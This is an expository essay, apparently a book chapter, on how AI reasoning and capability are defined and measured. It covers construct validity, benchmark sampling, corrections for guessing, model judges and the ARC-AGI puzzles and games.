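Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, define it as a process: a search for a chain of intermediate ideas that connects a question to its answer. Starting from a question x, the system moves through a series of states,

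s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁), …, sₖ = fₖ(sₖ₋₁),

and stops at the first state that passes a test of whether it has reached its goal. Both the choice of the next step and the decision to stop depend on what the system has found so far. A program that always runs the same five steps is not reasoning in this sense, however good its answers are.

One definition of reasoning separates it from memorization, which is reproducing text almost word for word, and from "comprehension", which here means answering by learned association. For example, one MMLU question asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. Someone who doesn't know the term "appeal to ignorance" can hardly work it out. A question in another benchmark asks where Sammy might go to find people, and the association between "people" and "populated areas" is enough to pick the right option.

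Under this definition, an item can test reasoning in one model and something else in another. A model that has seen three school word problems may have to reason about the next one, while a model that has seen 10,000 may answer out of habit. Evaluators can't distinguish the two by counting correct answers, so Nwadike and colleagues want them to score the steps a model writes down. The steps should be valid (each one is sound) and faithful (they reflect how the model reached its answer).

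Faithfulness is hard to establish. *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, a July 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine, describes several experiments. Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct written steps with wrong or irrelevant ones, and its performance on a formal reasoning task did not fall. Another group found that 30% to 60% of the steps in leading open models had very little effect on the answers. These results may not carry over to the best commercial models, whose developers do not publish the raw text. *Foundations of Large Language Models*, a 2025 textbook, warns that scoring a model's steps takes much more annotation than scoring its answer and is often not robust. A complex problem has a vast number of valid solutions, so graders can't just compare a model's steps with a stored solution.

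Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, accepts that writing out steps makes models more accurate, but she wants "the right answer for the right reason", because otherwise people can't know when to trust a model. She doesn't insist on this for every system. AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, is useful although nobody knows what associations it relies on. In the Quanta Magazine interview *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, she explains her concern with the distinction between competence and performance, which comes from psychology and linguistics. A test can overstate the competence of a student who has memorized a solution and fails when the problem changes slightly, or understate that of a student who knows the method but freezes in the exam.

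Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI judges models by their results, and told Quanta Magazine that it is "more interesting and more productive" to discuss what they can do than to explain their successes away. He dismissed well-known negative findings by Apple researchers as the product of a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. His best evidence is the unit distance problem, Paul Erdős's famous question about points in a plane, which a general-purpose OpenAI model solved in May 2026. Mitchell thinks the proof joined two areas of mathematics in a creative way, but she would still like to know how many wrong paths the model tried and how it recognized the right one.

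Unlike most results, a proof consists of reasoning, so mathematicians can check every step without knowing how the model found it. The unit distance proof therefore shows that the model can produce a sound chain of reasoning on a problem nobody had solved, which is more than mere imitation. But Bubeck also said that "the model is reasoning like a human would". That is a claim about how the model found the proof, and neither the proof nor the rewritten summary of the model's chain of thought that OpenAI released can support it.

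Mitchell's concern matters most where nobody will check the answers. Testers can investigate much of it through results, by altering the problems. If two models both score 95%, but one scores 94% and the other 60% after the numbers and wording are changed, the second was relying on something that doesn't transfer. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, wants a system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls this reasoning. Altering the problems does not help much with failures too rare to turn up in a test. For those, some knowledge of how a model reaches its answers would be valuable.

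Either definition can work if the tester states it and collects evidence that fits it. Under a process definition, unfaithful written steps don't prove that a model isn't reasoning, since it may be reasoning in ways the text doesn't record.

Programmers liked to give parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND". In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott advised them to use a name like "G0034" instead, and then see whether they could convince anyone that G0034 implemented some part of understanding. A tester can check a definition of reasoning the same way, by replacing the word "reasoning" with "G0034". If a colleague can no longer work out from the definition what test items to write, it was relying on the colleague's own idea of reasoning, and the concept is not yet systematized.

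### What would justify saying that a model can reason

Even with a clear definition of a skill, a tester must still decide how much evidence is needed before claiming that a model can, for example, reason. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three accounts of construct validity, each with a different standard for how much evidence is enough.

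Cronbach and Meehl's account is called nomological, from the Greek word for law. They held that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a network of lawlike relations to other constructs and to observable behaviour. For reasoning, Freiesleben would start with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used map of human abilities. It has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning and working memory above them, and a general factor at the top. A tester who follows this account would:

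1. write down which tasks make up reasoning and how it should relate to other abilities (closely to working memory, for instance, and hardly at all to emotional intelligence)
2. build a benchmark for each task, and check that its items are representative and new to the models, that it agrees with other benchmarks of the same task, and that it predicts any outside outcome it is supposed to predict
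3. combine the task scores into a weighted average, and check across many models that the expected relations hold
4. revise the benchmarks or the network where they do not.

After that, a high score supports the sentence "this model can reason", with "reason" meaning what the network says it means.

Samuel Messick and Michael Kane give an inferential account, in which validity belongs to the interpretation and use of a score. Before making a claim based on a score, a tester has to set out the reasoning that connects the two and support each assumption with evidence. She might have to show that the test items resemble the problems people will bring to the model, and that the model works as well in its real setting as in the test harness. Messick also included the ethical consequences of using the score in validity.

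Denny Borsboom's causal account of test validity is the most demanding. It requires that the skill being tested exists and that differences in it cause the differences in scores. To claim that a test measures a model's ability to reason, a tester would have to show that something in the model is that ability and that it produces the model's answers.

Freiesleben prefers the nomological account. He thinks it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute, so he doesn't want claims about models to depend on that idea. He finds the inferential account too broad and of little help in settling what reasoning is. The nomological account is also easier to apply to models than to people, because evaluators can simply run a model on one more benchmark, while psychologists struggle to give the same people dozens of tests.

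A defender of the inferential account can answer that the two accounts don't compete, since Kane himself accepts that theoretical constructs usually need such a network. Many decisions also don't require a theory of reasoning. A firm that wants a model to fill in tax forms needs an argument connecting the model's score to how well it will fill them in. Freiesleben concedes that inferential ideas will become more useful once attention shifts to the legal and ethical implications of scores. Regulators have already made that shift, since EU law counts benchmark results among the signs of systemic risk.

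Defenders of the causal account can point to research on models' inner workings. Freiesleben replies that this research has mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or the Golden Gate Bridge. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) provides more relevant evidence from reasoning models that judged written solutions. The study trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity to predict whether a solution's reasoning was valid, using cases the models had judged correctly. It then applied the classifier to solutions with a right answer and bad reasoning that the models had wrongly accepted. As a model worked through such a solution, the internal signal that the classifier read drifted towards reflecting whether the answer was right instead of whether the reasoning was valid. These results give the causal account some support, because the models do seem to represent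 whether an argument is valid. But a correct answer can override that signal, so it is not yet a reliable ability, and reading the signal with a classifier doesn't show that it causes the model's verdict.

Those who hold the causal view could also stop claiming that models have such abilities until someone finds them. Freiesleben considers this too strict, because people need words like "reasoning" to describe and predict what models do. Borsboom's objection to networks is that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben answers that a real cause would produce correlations, so a network that fits the data is at least a necessary condition for one.

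The objection is stronger for models than this reply suggests. In a sample that runs from small models to very large ones, the large ones will tend to do better at almost everything. Reasoning scores would then rise with working-memory scores, as the theory predicts, even if neither test measured what its name suggests. Reasoning scores would probably also rise with emotional intelligence scores, contrary to the theory, and the tester would have to decide whether the tests or the theory were wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first. That is sensible while benchmarks are poor, but it could lead testers to adjust them until models look like people. In at least one case the theory is more likely to be wrong, because it links reasoning to processing speed, yet small models usually answer faster than large ones. A tester can reduce the risk by writing down, before collecting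 scores, which relations between human skills she expects to find in models and what result would make her give one up.

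## Choosing and scoring the test items

A written definition of a skill determines which problems would test it, but doesn't provide a list of them to sample from. Testers have to find or write the items themselves, and how they do this limits what they can conclude from a score.

### Four ways to pick items

*Measuring what Matters*, the review of 445 benchmarks, distinguishes four sampling methods.

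| Method | Example | What a score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Convenience: take items that already exist | Reusing the questions from a school contest | A claim about those questions |
| Criterion: keep the items in a larger set that meet stated rules | Filtering recent machine learning papers to produce questions about the literature | A claim about items that pass the same rules |
| Targeted: map out the subject and pick items to cover it | Choosing news sources with differing opinions, to see whether a model can combine them | A comparison between the chosen parts, with no margin of error for the whole |
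| Random: define a set and draw from it by chance | Drawing informal passages from a database of papers, for models to rewrite as academic prose | An estimate for the whole set, with a margin of error |

Convenience sampling can hide gaps in what a benchmark tests. For example, contestants in the AIME, an American mathematics contest for schools, may not use calculators, so the problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A benchmark made of AIME problems therefore can't predict how a model will do with larger numbers, which language models have tended to handle badly. Adding ten more years of AIME papers wouldn't help, because they all have the same restriction. The gap may not matter if the model will have a calculator when it is used, but a tester can only judge that if she knows the gap exists.

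Of the four methods, only random sampling justifies a margin of error, and it needs a defined set to draw from. If a tester draws problems at random from ten algebra textbooks, the margin applies to all the problems in those books, but whether the books represent algebra is a matter of judgement.

### What the 445 benchmarks did

The reviewers began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened those down to 522, and 29 experts read them and kept 445. In a check on 50 papers, GPT-4o mini kept eight of the nine that a person would have kept. The review does not include benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper.

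To test their own consistency, two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers. Over 30 questions they agreed 68.1% of the time on average. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so they also calculated the Brennan–Prediger kappa:

κ = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Here P is the share of papers on which the two agreed, and k is the number of possible answers. Random answers would give a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement gives 1. The average kappa was 0.524, but it varied widely between questions.

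| Finding | Share of benchmarks | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper defines what it measures | 78.2% | 53.7% | 0.073 |
| The definition is contested | 47.8% of those with one | 48.8% | 0.317 |
| The items are complete real-world tasks | under 10% | 31.7% | 0.146 |
| Some items come from existing benchmarks | 42.6% | 54.2% | 0.561 |
| Some items are a random sample | 17.1% | 37.8% | 0.122 |
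| Exact matching contributes to the score | 81.3% | 55.4% | 0.512 |
| Statistical tests or error estimates support comparisons | 16.0% | not given | not given |
| The paper offers evidence of validity | 53.4% | 53.7% | 0.305 |

(Where reviewers could tick several answers, the agreement column gives the average overlap.)

The first row deserves little weight because the reviewers agreed less often than chance would predict. Two people who each answered "yes" at random for 78% of papers would agree about 66% of the time. Few papers were double-coded, so the low agreement may be partly due to chance, but experts apparently don't agree on what counts as defining a skill. The figures on reuse and exact matching are more reliable.

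Some of the review's numbers also conflict. The share of definitions that are contested is 47.8% in the text, but the appendix's counts of 225 contested and 203 widely agreed definitions imply 53%. The share of benchmarks that reused items from other benchmarks is 42.6% in the results section, but a later passage has 38.2% for reuse from benchmarks and human exams together.

The review also gives two figures for convenience sampling. In the results section, 12.3% of benchmarks used only convenience sampling and "another 27.0%" used it in part, for a total of 39.3%. The recommendations section gives the total as 27.0%. The higher figure fits the other numbers better. Benchmarks that used a single method add up to 47.6%, so if the reviewers recorded a method for every benchmark, the other 52.4% used at least two each. The shares for partial use of each method should therefore add up to at least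 104.8%. They add up to 110.2% if the total for convenience sampling is 39.3%, but only 97.9% if it is 27.0%. Because the reviewers agreed poorly about sampling, the estimate should be no more precise than "between a quarter and two-fifths".

### How the best-known broad tests came about

MMLU, the 57-subject test behind Google's claim about "general" capability, is largely a convenience sample. Students collected its questions from free material online, including practice questions for graduate admission and medical licensing exams. BIG-bench instead used an open call for tasks that seemed beyond the models of the time, and about 450 people contributed more than 200. The tasks vary widely, but the mix depends on who chose to contribute.

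MMLU and BIG-bench are now too easy for the leading models, which passed 90% on MMLU years ago. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which describes the methods of the independent tester Artificial Analysis, lists MMLU's harder successor, MMLU-Pro, under "legacy evaluations" and doesn't list BIG-bench.

Humanity's Last Exam was a response to such high scores. Nearly 1,000 experts wrote questions at graduate level or above, and the organizers rejected any question that leading models could answer. When the test came out in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and OpenAI's o1 8%, according to the University of Sydney (2026). In 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 scored 60.9% without tools and 65.0% with them, according to the software company Vellum. Artificial Analysis now treats the full exam as a legacy test too, and uses a 1,000-question set called HLE-Diamond.

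The organizers had removed the questions that models could answer, so GPT-4o's early score of 2.7% doesn't measure how much it knew of what experts know. This filtering can also raise the share of questions with a wrong answer in the key. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with a wrong answer in the key, and the screening models can answer 80% of the sound ones. The filter then keeps 190 sound questions and probably all 50 faulty ones, so the faulty share rises from 5% to 21%. A perfect model would score 79%, and readers might mistake the shortfall for a limit on its knowledge.

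Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, chose items by nearly the opposite rule. Their 544 prompts had to be simple, relatable and surprising for a leading model to fail, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five models get 96% to 98% right on a single try. Kelly and colleagues stress a lower figure, an average of 85.8% when a model must get all four prompts in a related family right. Much of that drop comes from requiring four successes in a row, since four independent tries at 97% would all succeed only 88.5% of the time. But the lower figure is the relevant one for a user who needs the model to be right every time.

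Leading models score about 60% on one "exam" and 97% on the other, mostly because the two teams selected items by different rules. Neither score estimates how much human knowledge or everyday competence a model has. Both tests are still useful for comparing models, if readers remember which items the rules left out.

### Mapping a subject before sampling it

Another approach is to draw up the missing list of items to sample from. For tests of useful work, one already exists in O*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that sampling from it is a mistake for anyone tracking the most advanced models, because they expect AI revenue to come first from a few sectors. They cover 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, and deliberately leave out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scores 12%. Their choice of fields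 is reasonable for an investor, but an insurer would learn little from the result.

No such catalogue exists for mathematical skill, so Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025), in *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, had a model write one. Their method, called ACE, works in stages:

1. A "scientist" model, OpenAI's o4-mini, divides mathematics into 10 areas and then into 78 capabilities, such as factoring expressions.
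2. It writes problems for each capability and solves them.
3. In a separate pass, it checks the solutions and discards tasks that seem wrong. This left 8,529 tasks, about 109 per capability.
4. The model under test attempts the tasks and earns a point when its answer matches the stored one.

The map shows differences that a single average would hide. OpenAI's o3-mini did slightly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet in geometry, number theory and probability, but worse in linear algebra and differential equations.

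ACE can also avoid testing every capability. It places the descriptions of capabilities in a space where similar ones lie close together, then uses the scores so far to predict the rest and estimate how uncertain each prediction is. Next it tests the capability that should reduce the overall uncertainty most. This works only if a model does about equally well on capabilities with similar descriptions. In a trial with o3-mini, ACE could test half of the 78 capabilities, and the other half were used to check its predictions. The errors shrank as testing went on, but 78 is a small number for a method meant to handle thousands.

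Afkanpour and colleagues checked 180 tasks by hand. Of the 159 that o4-mini had accepted, only one had a wrong solution, which is impressive. Of the 21 it had rejected, 14 were fine, and some of these were probably rejected because the software couldn't read multi-line answers. However, the check covered only 12 capabilities and couldn't show whether the 78 capabilities were the right ones. Afkanpour and colleagues also found that many tasks within a capability were very similar, so 109 tasks may provide less information than 109 distinct tasks would.

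A map of capabilities lets a tester say exactly what she sampled from and lets a critic point to what is missing. But this map represents o4-mini's idea of mathematics, and its tasks each have a reference answer to match. Proofs fit this format badly because they rarely have a single correct wording. Mathematicians could review the list of 78 capabilities in an afternoon, and their review would be stronger evidence of content validity than another thousand tasks.

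### Guessing and answer formats

A model that knows nothing will still get about a quarter of four-option questions right. The standard correction for k options is

corrected score = (score − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Corrected for guessing, a score of 70% on four-option questions becomes (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 60%. With ten options, it becomes 67%. The calculation is the same as for the reviewers' kappa, with right answers in place of agreements.

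The correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or picks at random. Suppose a model knows 40% of the answers and can rule out two options on each of the rest. It will guess half of those correctly and score 70%. The correction will again give 60%, which is too high. The correction doesn't change how models rank if they all answer the same questions. It matters when someone reads the score as the share of questions a model can solve, or compares tests with different numbers of options.

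Open answers are harder to guess, but correct ones can be marked wrong because of their format. *Measuring what Matters* found that 21.1% of the benchmarks it reviewed required a structured format such as JSON. A model that solves 90% of the problems but breaks the format in a tenth of its correct answers will score 81%. The review recommends testing the format separately and allowing retries, so that testers can tell formatting mistakes from a lack of the skill. For the open questions in HLE-Diamond, Artificial Analysis uses a model to judge whether an answer is equivalent to the stored one, so "0.75" and "3/4" can both count as correct.

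Scores also depend on how strictly partial success is treated. On GDP.pdf, a test of answering questions from long documents, Artificial Analysis gives credit only when an answer meets every point of its marking guide. If each question has ten points and a model meets each one 95% of the time, independently, it will pass only about 60% of the questions. This rule makes sense when one wrong figure would ruin a report, but a reader who mistook 60% for the model's accuracy on individual points would badly underrate it.

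### Models as judges

Exact matching can be a far worse way to score answers than asking a model to judge them, even though it looks more objective. *Measurement Without Validity*, a survey covering 55 papers on testing AI agents, cites an experiment in which a program graded answers by searching for a set piece of text. Its kappa (agreement corrected for chance) against human graders was 0.049, close to chance. A single GPT-4o-mini judge reached 0.567 and a panel of three models 0.432, while two people reached 0.835 with each other. Of the 55 papers, 26 report no chance-corrected agreement. The papers were chosen to illustrate different failings, so the share in the whole field may be lower.

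In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 model judges on three benchmarks. On MT-Bench, where experts had compared pairs of answers, the judges agreed with the experts 79% to 85% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance given how often each rater gives each verdict, was only 0.38 to 0.51.

Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between percentage agreement and kappa to chance agreement, but that is unlikely to explain all of it. If two raters each choose the first answer half the time, 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.70. The percentages exclude pairs that the experts called a tie, but kappa apparently includes them, so the judges may be bad at recognizing ties. On JudgeBench, whose items have objectively correct answers, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.88 and the weakest judge 0.27. A judge's performance on one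 kind of item is also a poor predictor of its performance on another. For example, Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench.

Repeating the grading doesn't reveal a consistent bias. Two of the judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave almost identical verdicts on repeated runs. But when Norman and colleagues showed them each pair of answers in both orders, the answer in one position won about 69% of the time with Qwen and 63% with Gemini, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge. Testers can reduce this bias by running both orders and averaging the results. An older complaint, that judges favour long answers, hardly applied to any of the 21 judges in the study, at least under the one set of instructions tested.

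Scores can vary more between judges than between repeated trials with the same judge. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a judge agreed with itself 86% of the time on repeated trials, while different judges agreed with each other 76% of the time. Agreement between judges also doesn't guarantee agreement with people. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared two small models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with human raters and found correlations of only 0.275 and 0.340. The two models agreed more with each other than with the human raters, and both scored too generously, by 23 and 9.5 points on average.

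Model judges can do much better with a specific marking guide. *SecRespond* (2026), a test of how AI agents respond to a computer break-in, used three judges with a shared guide. A security expert marked a random sample without seeing their scores. The expert's scores and the judges' scores had a correlation of 0.96 and differed by at most one point on 98% of the checkpoints. The judges were slightly stricter. Only one expert took part, so we don't know how much a second expert's scores would have differed, but the result shows that a model judge can be good enough when the guide leaves little room for personal judgment.

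A tester who uses a judge should therefore have people mark a random sample of the same answers, then correct for the judge's errors. Suppose the judge passes 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. A model that is right 60% of the time will score 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 65%, and one that is right 90% of the time will score 87.5%, so a gap of 30 points shrinks to 22.5. The tester can recover the true rates by subtracting 0.20 from each score and dividing by 0.75, the difference between the two pass rates. This is a more general form of the guessing correction. It works only if the judge's error rates are the same for both models, so people need to mark answers from each. A judge that is lenient towards confident prose, for example, will pass more wrong answers from a model that writes that way.

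## The ARC-AGI puzzles as a test of general intelligence

The answer to each of the first ARC-AGI puzzles is a small grid of coloured squares that is either right or wrong, so testers don't need a human or machine judge. The series is also the fullest attempt so far to define an abstract skill and then design a test to fit the definition. François Chollet, then at Google, published the definition in 2019 along with 800 of the first 1,000 puzzles, and kept the other 200 private for testing. New versions followed in 2025 and 2026, and GPT-6 Astra has scored 95% or more on all three versions.

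### Why skill is not intelligence

Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill at a task is poor evidence of a machine's intelligence, because developers can produce skill with training data or built-in knowledge. Nobody is born knowing chess, so we can infer that a person who plays it well is good at learning. A chess program's skill may instead come from its programmers' knowledge, or from more practice games than a person could play in a lifetime. On this view, a task can demonstrate intelligence only if the task is to learn many new tasks.

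He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. In his formula each task contributes roughly

value × skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average contribution over a chosen range of tasks. The terms are:

- Value is how much we care about the task. Chollet accepts that this is subjective.
- Skill is the level the system must reach to count as having solved the task. A system that reaches it only some of the time gets proportionally less credit.
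- Generalization difficulty is the share of the shortest solution that still has to be worked out, given the system's starting state and the shortest program that does best on the training examples. If that program already solves the task, the difficulty is zero.
- Priors are the share of the solution that the system's starting state supplies.
- Experience is the relevant new information the system receives during training, again as a share of the solution.

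Suppose the shortest program that solves a task is 1,000 bits long, and two systems reach the same skill. System A starts with 100 of the relevant bits, receives 300 in training and has a generalization difficulty of 0.5, so its score is 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.25. System B starts with 600 bits, receives 200 and has a generalization difficulty of 0.2, so its score is 0.2 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.25. By this measure, A is five times as intelligent as B on this task, though they would do equally well on a test of skill.

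Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because they depend on the lengths of shortest programs, as Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence does. Legg and Hutter want a universal scale, but Chollet thinks we can only measure intelligence over a stated range of tasks. For general AI, he chooses the tasks that matter to people.

### A puzzle in words

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, tries to hold priors and experience steady instead of measuring them. For the priors, Chollet relied on Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology about what people know from birth. It has four parts:

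- objects hold together, persist and affect each other by contact
- some objects are agents that pursue goals
- small numbers can be compared, added and subtracted
- space has distances, directions, insides and outsides.

The puzzles use no words, arrows or pictures of real things, and no quantity much above ten. To limit the solver's experience with each puzzle, only about three examples are given. Each example is a pair of input and output grids, which can be up to 30 by 30 cells and use ten colours. The solver has to work out the rule and build the whole output grid for a new input, including choosing its size. One wrong cell makes the answer wrong, though Chollet allowed three attempts.

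In one ARC-AGI puzzle, a red object moves towards a blue one until they touch. A simple version might have three examples. In the first, three empty rows separate a red bar from a blue square below it, and in the output the bar has moved down three rows. In the second, five empty columns separate the bar from a square to its right, and the bar moves five columns right. In the third, the bar moves two columns left to reach the square. The rule "move the bar towards the square until they touch" fits all three examples, while "move the bar down three rows" fits only the first. In the test input, the square is above the bar with four empty rows between them, so the bar should move up four rows, a direction that none of the examples showed.

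Chollet acknowledged that although three people with high IQs had together solved every puzzle, nobody had tested whether ARC scores predict anything else. He called his claims for the test "highly speculative" and warned that "unintelligent shortcuts" might be found. He also advised test designers to avoid tasks for which developers can generate new training data at will.

### From ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2

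The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit Chollet co-founded, now runs the tests. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives most of the history behind this table.

| Version | What the solver does | People | Early result | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infers a rule from a few pairs of grids | About 30 seconds a puzzle | About 20% (contest winner, 2020) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | The same, with several rules that interact | About 300 seconds a puzzle | 3% or less (o3, April 2025) | 95.0% |
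| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Learns an unexplained game by playing it | At least two of ten testers finished each game | 0.5% or less (four leading models) | 99.9% |

The 2020 winner searched through combinations of hand-written operations, a method that shows little general intelligence. In 2024 contestants reached 53.5% with test-time training, in which a model adjusts its weights to the test puzzles before answering. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7% within a cost limit of $10,000 and 87.5% with much more computing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* called the result a significant leap. However, OpenAI had trained the model on some ARC data, and ARC Prize had not tested a version trained without it. The version of o3 that OpenAI released the next spring scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at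 medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025).

A middling score on ARC-AGI-1 doesn't require a large model or broad knowledge. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card, and it solved 44% of the public puzzles. But language models that answer without reasoning first still do badly on the test, and the foundation says it showed the arrival of reasoning models when no other benchmark did.

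ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids but made the rules more complex, and the foundation tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people to make sure they were solvable. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports a top score of 24% in the 2025 contest. By December 2025, ARC Prize had verified higher scores for commercial systems: 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, at $2.20 a puzzle, and 54% for a system by the company Poetiq that repeatedly revised Gemini 3 Pro's solutions, at $30 a puzzle.

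A year later, four teams passed 85% in the 2026 contest, and the winner reached 91.25% on the private puzzles, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. Every winning entry is open source and runs offline. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard with an open model. Several agents separately write and test programs that turn each input into its output, and another agent inspects and revises the results. Systems built for ARC-AGI-2 have now solved it, so a high score on it can't by itself establish that a system is general.

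### The games of ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with games that come without instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours, can press a few keys and sometimes click, and must find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The designers wanted to test exploration and goal-setting as well as inference. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models and 55 private ones for the contest. The unpublished games are harder and use different mechanics so that practice on the public games helps less.

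The scoring is closer to Chollet's definition than a count of solved puzzles, because it measures how much experience of a game a player needs. For each completed level,

level score = (human actions / model's actions)², up to a limit of 1.15

A model that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline to finish a level scores 25% for that level, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights rise from 1/15 for the first level to 5/15 for the last, so a model that plays the first four levels as efficiently as the baseline and fails the last scores 10/15, or 67%. A model that finishes every level of every game with twice the baseline's actions scores only 25%, which could be misread as solving a quarter of the games.

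The human figure is also easy to misread. At the launch on 25 March, ARC Prize (2026) announced that humans score 100% and frontier AI 0.26%. At least two of the ten testers for each game finished it, so every game is solvable, but most individuals would score well below 100%. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's logs that the average tester scored 48%.

### How much the harness mattered

ARC Prize first tested the models with a minimal harness, giving each one no tools and the same short prompt telling it to win the game. The foundation wanted an equal comparison between companies, and it argued that a future general intelligence wouldn't need "task-specific external handholding". In its own earlier trials, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a variant of one game without a harness and 97.1% with one from researchers at Duke. On another game, it scored 0.0% either way. The foundation reasonably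 concluded that specially built harnesses don't transfer well to new games. But the result on the first game also showed that a score of zero doesn't always reflect a limit of the model.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identified two problems with the harness used to run the model. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time from a record of moves and brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized long histories, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much output. Earlier that year, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had examined 160 replays and reasoning traces from models that scored under 0.5%.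 Some of the confusion in such traces probably came from lost memory.

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra under both conditions itself, on the semi-private games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% with a "provider adapter" that preserves its reasoning and summarizes long conversations. The 99.9% is the best of six settings for reasoning effort, but the setting made little difference with the adapter, since the other five scored between 96.7% and 98.6%. With the standard harness, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

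| Model | Standard harness | Reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |

(The last three rows are results that ARC Prize released on 4 December 2026, as Faisal relays them.)

GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two settings as Astra and reached only 38.3%, on easier games, so most of the distance to Astra's 99.9% must come from the newer model. The Next Web's headline on Astra's two scores, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, therefore goes too far. The standard harness doesn't isolate the model either, since it also tests how well a model writes notes to itself. People taking the test can remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so I would use the adapter score to compare models with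 people. I would use the standard score to compare companies under identical conditions. ARC Prize now publishes both.

With the adapter and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful tester on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games. However, action counts exclude the cost of the model's reasoning. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the foundation paid its testers about $13 per game before bonuses.

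The organizers call the result a major milestone and say that Astra "clears this bar", meaning that it can efficiently work out how an unfamiliar environment behaves and reach goals without instructions. They do not claim that Astra is an artificial general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, and ARC Prize notes that they lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. ARC Prize is developing ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal reports should arrive in early 2027 and test whether models can come up with new ideas.

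### How models solve the puzzles

A correct grid doesn't reveal which rule produced it. In 2025 Melanie Mitchell's group investigated this with ConceptARC, a set of easier puzzles each built around one idea, such as inside and outside. They asked models to produce the grid and state the rule in words. When the grids came as text, the best models were about as accurate as people, but their stated rules relied more often than people's on surface features that happened to fit the examples. When the grids came as images, accuracy fell sharply, but models often stated the intended rule and then failed to apply it. Counting correct grids therefore overestimated the models' grasp of the ideas with text and underestimated it with images. Those models are now old, and a stated rule may not be the one a model used, but higher scores alone don't show that accuracy has become a better measure of whether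 models grasp the ideas.

Models leave more evidence of how they work when they play the games. Astra keeps notes on objects, coordinates and planned moves in a compact shorthand that it invents as it plays. In a separate trial where it could run code, it wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a path-finder, added rules for combat, then modelled the guards' patrols and checked its predictions against what happened.

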